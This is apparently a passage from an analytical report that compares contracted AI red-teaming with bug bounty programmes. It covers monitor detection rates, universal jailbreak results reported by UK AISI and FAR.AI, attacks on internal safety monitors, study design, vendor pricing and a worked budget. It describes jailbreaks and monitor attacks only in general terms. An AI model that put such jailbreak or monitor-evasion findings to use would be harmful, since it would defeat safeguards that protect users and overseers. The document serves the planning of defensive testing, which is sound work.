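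Whether testers are contracted or paid through a bounty, a developer can check its own logs to see if a monitor flagged them. OpenAI ran two days of ChatGPT agent red-team traffic through its enforcement system, which queued every active tester for human review, and staff banned them all. That is encouraging, though the testers probably had little reason to hide. In a harder test, which used borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier monitor had missed, the new monitor caught about 84% of the content it should have.

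Bounty testers can't test some monitors because outsiders don't normally have access to them. In July 2026 UK AISI described attacking monitors of this kind, which leading AI companies use internally. In November it warned that one component of such tests can undermine a claim that a monitor is reliable. Anyone judging the results should therefore ask how the testers chose their attacks, as well as how many the monitor caught.

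### Why crowds and experts are hard to compare

In Anthropic's public challenge, the four people who answered all eight questions each spent at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. UK AISI's expert took just over seven hours to break the stronger of its two systems. These times are not a fair comparison of experts with the public, because the two tests had different targets, questions and standards of success, and the 50-hour average leaves out everyone in the crowd who failed.

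The choice of model can affect results enough to hide any difference between testers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI attacked four models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed by a factor of more than 100. If a crowd tested the weakest of these models and experts tested the strongest, the crowd could look far more skilled.

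Results for the same model can differ depending on testers' access and timing. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol costing less than an estimated $14,000, but UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before launch. These results can both be right, because UK AISI had inside access and OpenAI had since worked to block the attacks UK AISI reported.

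The definition of success matters too. Claude Fable 5 also withstood FAR.AI's testing. But Franco (2026) ran an automated campaign against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and concluded that even the best-tested models remain "reliably breakable". A model can resist every attempt to find a single method for getting answers to weapons questions and still answer some harmful requests when software tries hundreds of thousands of times.

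The order of testing creates a less obvious bias. Suppose the bakery's chatbot has ten flaws, all equally hard to find, and each group would find half of the flaws present when it tests. The experts go first and find five, which the bakery fixes. The crowd then finds two or three of the remaining five, so the experts look about twice as good even though the groups are equally skilled. The ChatGPT agent results have this bias, because the bounty began after OpenAI had patched flaws that several groups of experts had reported.

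A fair test would use the same system, questions and grader for both pools, randomly assign testers from each pool to ordinary or inside access, give them all the same number of hours, and delay any repairs until the end. The ChatGPT agent tests and Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 programmes didn't do this. Such a test would also need more experts than developers usually hire. OpenAI's biology campaign on ChatGPT agent had 16, but if 10% of the crowd and 30% of the experts could succeed, a study would need about 62 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

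## Costing the two and dividing a budget

Without a study like that, a developer can't know which kind of tester would find more flaws in its system, but it can work out what each would cost if it includes expenses beyond the advertised price.

A developer that runs a bounty pays rewards and usually a platform fee. Someone must also triage every report, including the worthless ones. Testers may need free access to the model, and although one short question costs the developer little, the total adds up. At two cents an attempt, the 695,000 attempts on the oldest of Anthropic's four classifier systems would have cost about $14,000. The roughly $20 an hour that Anthropic spent on testing in 2024 covered only the rewards.

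Under a contract, the testers' fee is usually the largest expense. The developer also has to prepare the threat model, set up a secure copy of the system, keep an engineer available to answer questions, and pay for a retest.

The cost of repairing a flaw depends on the flaw, not on who found it, so repair costs matter little when comparing the two kinds of testing. They matter a great deal to the total budget, though, because a developer that spends everything on testing can't afford to fix the flaws it finds.

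### Public prices

Some testing firms publish their rates for UK government customers. Razorthorn Security's *Cybersecurity Consulting & Testing Pricing Matrix* (2025) lists AI red teaming at £1,000 to £1,350 for an eight-hour day, or £125 to £169 an hour. Its ordinary penetration testing, in which hired hackers try to break into a system, costs £900 to £1,150 a day. Another supplier's rate card, *G Cloud 14* (2026), lists AI penetration testing at £1,600 a day, a third more than its ordinary testing. These are asking prices, and Razorthorn considers discounts for larger jobs.

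Procurement notices are better evidence because they record what a buyer agreed to pay. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that UK AISI belongs to, has published several. In February 2024, it hired Turing Innovations to red-team AI models with human experts (DSIT, 2024). The notice lists two values for the contract, £107,166.82 and £160,750.23, and mentions a change in time and value. The second figure is exactly 50% higher, apparently because the price rose while the work was under way. DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* confirms that a variation pushed the contract over a reporting threshold.

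Preparation can cost even more. DSIT (2024) agreed to pay Faculty, an AI company, £298,630 to map how attackers might get around the safeguards on several commercial AI systems. PublicTechnology described a contract worth almost £460,000 under which Pattern Labs would spend the first of six months on scoping, then meet a UK AISI researcher every week. DSIT (2024) also awarded Gray Swan £440,000 for four months' work on tests of hacking ability and of agents' safeguards. These suppliers were doing research and building reusable tests, so a company that wants one product tested can expect to pay less.

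Bounty platforms mostly quote their prices privately, and the prices they do publish can be misleading. On Amazon's software marketplace, HackerOne lists its whole platform at $500,000 a year. *PTAAS*, its listing for penetration testing alone, has the same price, so the number is probably a placeholder. Vendr, which helps companies buy software, puts HackerOne's platform fees at $20,000 to over $200,000 a year, with annual reward budgets that commonly start at $50,000. The European platform YesWeHack lists its *Bug Bounty Program* on the same marketplace at $99,999 a month, but it charges UK government customers between £25,000 and £380,000 a year.

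The maximum value of a contract is no better a guide. The US General Services Administration signed a bounty contract worth up to $10.9 million with HackerOne in 2020, but Federal Compass' *General Services Administration Award* records only $797,500 committed under it.

Smaller companies can buy cheaper services. Bugcrowd's *Crowdsourced Security Platform for Pen Testing, Bug Bounty, and More* lists standard penetration tests at $5,000 to $15,000. For $3,588 a year, Bugcrowd will also run a channel for the public to report flaws and triage the first 15 reports. Synack (2026) sells a set of checks for common AI flaws, such as prompt injection, and the version for US government customers costs $10,500. Synack recommends combining these checks with a broader test, the shortest of which costs $36,000, and charges separately for platform subscriptions.

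### "No findings, no invoice"

Companies that sell bug bounty programs often claim that customers pay only for results. For example, YesWeHack's *They said AI would kill Bug Bounty. The data says otherwise* (2026) includes the line "No findings, no invoice."

YesWeHack (2025) describes its service as "pay-for-results", but that is true only of the rewards. According to YesWeHack's *Bug Bounty Program* (2025), customers also buy an annual licence, billed annually, which costs at least £25,000 whatever the testers find. Customers are invoiced for rewards in advance and pay the money into an account, but they can withdraw what they don't use, and YesWeHack takes no commission on rewards.

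A YesWeHack licence that includes triage costs £27,000 for up to 100 reports, £49,000 for up to 500 and £95,000 for up to 1,000. Worthless reports presumably count towards the limit too, so a customer could pay more in a year when testers found nothing useful. Bugcrowd's fees are non-refundable, and HackerOne's marketplace listing offers no refunds.

A developer can avoid the fee by hosting its own bounty, but then its staff must do all the triage. The slogan is therefore inaccurate for any developer that reads the reports it receives.

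### A worked budget

Suppose the bakery has grown into a chain of 200 shops and wants outsiders to test its purchasing assistant. It could hire six experts for 80 hours each at $150 an hour. Or it could run a bounty for a year, paying $2,000 for each of 12 valid findings and $30,000 to a platform. It would expect 400 reports, and its staff, who cost $100 an hour, would spend 1.5 hours triaging each one. These figures are invented.

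| | Engagement | Bounty | Bounty with twice the reports | Bounty with no valid findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' fees or rewards | $72,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 | $0 |
| Triage | – | $60,000 | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| Platform fee | – | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | $72,000 | $114,000 | $174,000 | $90,000 |

Triage costs more than the rewards and the platform fee combined. In the third column, the chain pays an extra $60,000 for 400 more reports and learns nothing from them. In the last column, it owes $90,000 even though it has no findings.

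The engagement is cheaper here, but changing any one of several assumptions would reverse that.

| Assumption | In the example | The bounty becomes cheaper if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 400 | Below 120 |
| Triage time per report | 1.5 hours | Below 27 minutes |
| Experts' hourly rate | $150 | Above $237.50 |
| Total expert hours | 480 | Above 760 |
| Extra preparation, access and retesting for the engagement | $0 | Above $42,000 |

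The number of reports is probably the hardest of these to predict. If 120 reports yield 12 valid findings, one in ten is valid. Sophos has paid for about 19% of the submissions to its software bounty. At that rate, the chain would get its 12 findings from about 63 reports and spend roughly $63,000 in total. At curl in 2025, fewer than 5% of reports described real vulnerabilities, and a rate that low would make the bounty much more expensive than the engagement. The chain could restrict who may report, but it might lose some of the people who find serious flaws.

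The experts' rate is also uncertain. At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, Razorthorn charges about $163 to $219 an hour, so $150 is a little low, but the engagement would still be cheaper than the bounty at those rates. At the £1,600 day rate, or $260 an hour, the engagement would cost $124,800. If the price instead rose by half partway through, as DSIT's seems to have done, the engagement would cost $108,000, still slightly less than the bounty.

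Reducing the platform fee wouldn't reverse the ranking, because the bounty would cost $84,000 even with no fee. But a large fee can exceed all the other costs combined. A $200,000 fee, near the top of Vendr's range, would bring the bounty's total to $284,000.

The chain could also pay a platform to do the triage. YesWeHack's £49,000 licence would replace the $30,000 fee and the $60,000 of staff time, bringing the cost of the bounty down to about $88,000 at the same exchange rate. The chain's staff would still have to read the valid reports, and might have to wait for the platform to send them. In October 2026 one customer complained on HackerOne's marketplace page that triage often ran months past the agreed deadline. Another blamed slower triage on the rise in AI-assisted testing, and said HackerOne was automating more of its checks to catch up.

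Least Authority's *Security Audits, Managed Crowdsourced Security, and Bug Bounty Programs* argues that audits have a predictable price, while bounty costs vary with the number and severity of reports. Least Authority sells audits, so it has an interest in this comparison, and DSIT's contract shows that fixed prices sometimes change. But a client usually has to agree before a contract's cost increases, while testers can double a bounty's triage bill without the client's approval by sending in more reports.

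### Why cost per finding misleads

Dividing total cost by the number of findings can make the more expensive option look like the better buy. If the chain's experts report six valid findings, each costs $12,000. The bounty's 12 findings cost $9,500 each, but the bounty costs $42,000 more in total.

Suppose three of the experts' six findings would let a stranger take the chain's money, but only one of the bounty's 12 would. The engagement then costs $24,000 per critical finding and the bounty costs $114,000. The chain could make either arrangement look better by choosing what to count. It could also lower the bounty's cost per finding by accepting near-duplicates as separate flaws, though it would pay more in total.

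The cost per valid finding also rises as the product improves. If the chain repairs its assistant and next year's 400 reports include only six valid findings, it will pay $102,000 in all, or $17,000 for each. A manager who judges the programme by that number might cancel it, even though the number rose because the repairs worked.

When the chain is paying for coverage or assurance, the cost per threat examined is a more useful measure than the cost per finding, as long as the chain also looks at who did the work and what access they had. The six experts have 480 hours between them, enough to spend 40 hours on each of the 12 threats in the chain's threat model, at $6,000 a threat. If they find nothing, the cost per finding is infinite, but the chain still has what it paid for, a record of 40 hours of failed attempts on every threat.

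### An order for combining them

A developer with enough money can use both approaches, and it will usually do better to start with a contract.

| Step | Move on when | Sign that it came too early |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted testing of the worst harms, before release | The experts have examined each of those harms, and the repairs have survived a retest | Engineers replace the version under attack before the testers finish |
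| Small invited bounty on the safeguard | Testers have put in serious hours, new reports mostly repeat known methods, and triage staff are ready for an open programme | Most testers get through on the first day with the same trick |
| Open bounty | The system or the threat changes | The number of unread reports grows every week |
| New engagement | The repairs have survived a retest, and the bounty's rules cover the new features | The testers' log mostly repeats the previous one |

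The contract comes first because it is most important to find the worst harms before release. The chain would ask its experts to test whether a stranger can get the assistant to pay him, and would postpone the launch if he can. An open pool couldn't help at this stage unless its testers had access to the unreleased system.

The invited bounty then checks whether the experts missed anything. It should concentrate on the safeguard the chain relies on most, such as the rule that the assistant must ask before paying a new account. Paying by result makes sense at this stage because the easy attacks should already fail. A small pool also lets the developer test the bounty's rules. If two reviewers disagree about whether to pay for a report, they can settle it much more easily with 20 testers waiting for an answer than with 2,000.

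Before opening the bounty to everyone, the chain should have a second reviewer available in case more reports arrive than it forecasts, or announce that it may pause intake, as curl did for a month. The forecast of 400 reports a year is about eight a week, or 12 hours of work. If twice as many arrive and the reviewer still has only 12 hours, eight reports will go unread every week, or about 400 over a year, and some could describe serious flaws.

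A new engagement is worth paying for when the threat model is out of date. This could happen if the chain lets the assistant sign contracts with mills or moves it to a more capable model, or if someone releases a tool that automates attacks on agents. The open bounty can keep running between engagements, and a serious report about something missing from the threat model is a good reason to schedule the next engagement sooner.

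Suppose the chain has $300,000 for a year after setting aside money for preparation, access and repairs. It spends $72,000 on the first engagement and $40,000 on an invited bounty that it hosts itself (a $25,000 prize plus 100 reports at $150 each). An open bounty takes another $114,000. That leaves $74,000, just enough for a second engagement. But if the open bounty's reports double, only $14,000 is left and the chain can't test its next big change. It would be safer to reserve $72,000 for the second engagement at the start and limit the open bounty to what remains.

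Sellers on both sides recommend something like this order. Least Authority favours audits before release and crowdsourced testing of systems already in use. Bozdemir, in *How to Choose the Right AI Testing Approach*, suggests adding AI checks to an ordinary penetration test for a simple chatbot, adding red teaming once the AI handles sensitive data, and combining red teaming with a bounty once it can use tools. She works for HackerOne, which sells all of these. Her order depends more on the product's complexity than on its release date, so a company launching an agent would start near the top of her scale.

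### The case for starting with a bounty

There are good arguments for running the bounty first. A developer that doesn't know how its product fails will write a poor threat model, and may pay experts $72,000 to examine the wrong threats. A few months of bounty reports could show it where to look. It could also hire the best bounty testers for the expert engagement. And if the product is already public, attackers can target it before the developer has signed a contract with the experts.

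Triage costs weaken the argument for having a crowd clear away the easy flaws before the expensive experts arrive. If an expert takes ten hours to find and write up an easy flaw, it costs $1,500. A bounty for the same flaw might be only $500, but in the worked example triage covers about 33 reports for each valid one, which adds $5,000. If one report in five were valid, triage would add only $750 and the crowd would be slightly cheaper, before counting the platform fee.

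Starting with a bounty therefore suits a public product whose flaws are easy to confirm and not very dangerous. The bakery's original chatbot is a good example because it has been answering customers for a year and can leak nothing more sensitive than a rye recipe. For an assistant that can pay bills, starting with a bounty is suitable only if the crowd attacks a copy connected to a simulated bank. A developer that has already launched such an assistant without testing it should restrict the payments the assistant can make, hire experts, and give anyone who finds a flaw in the meantime a way to report it.
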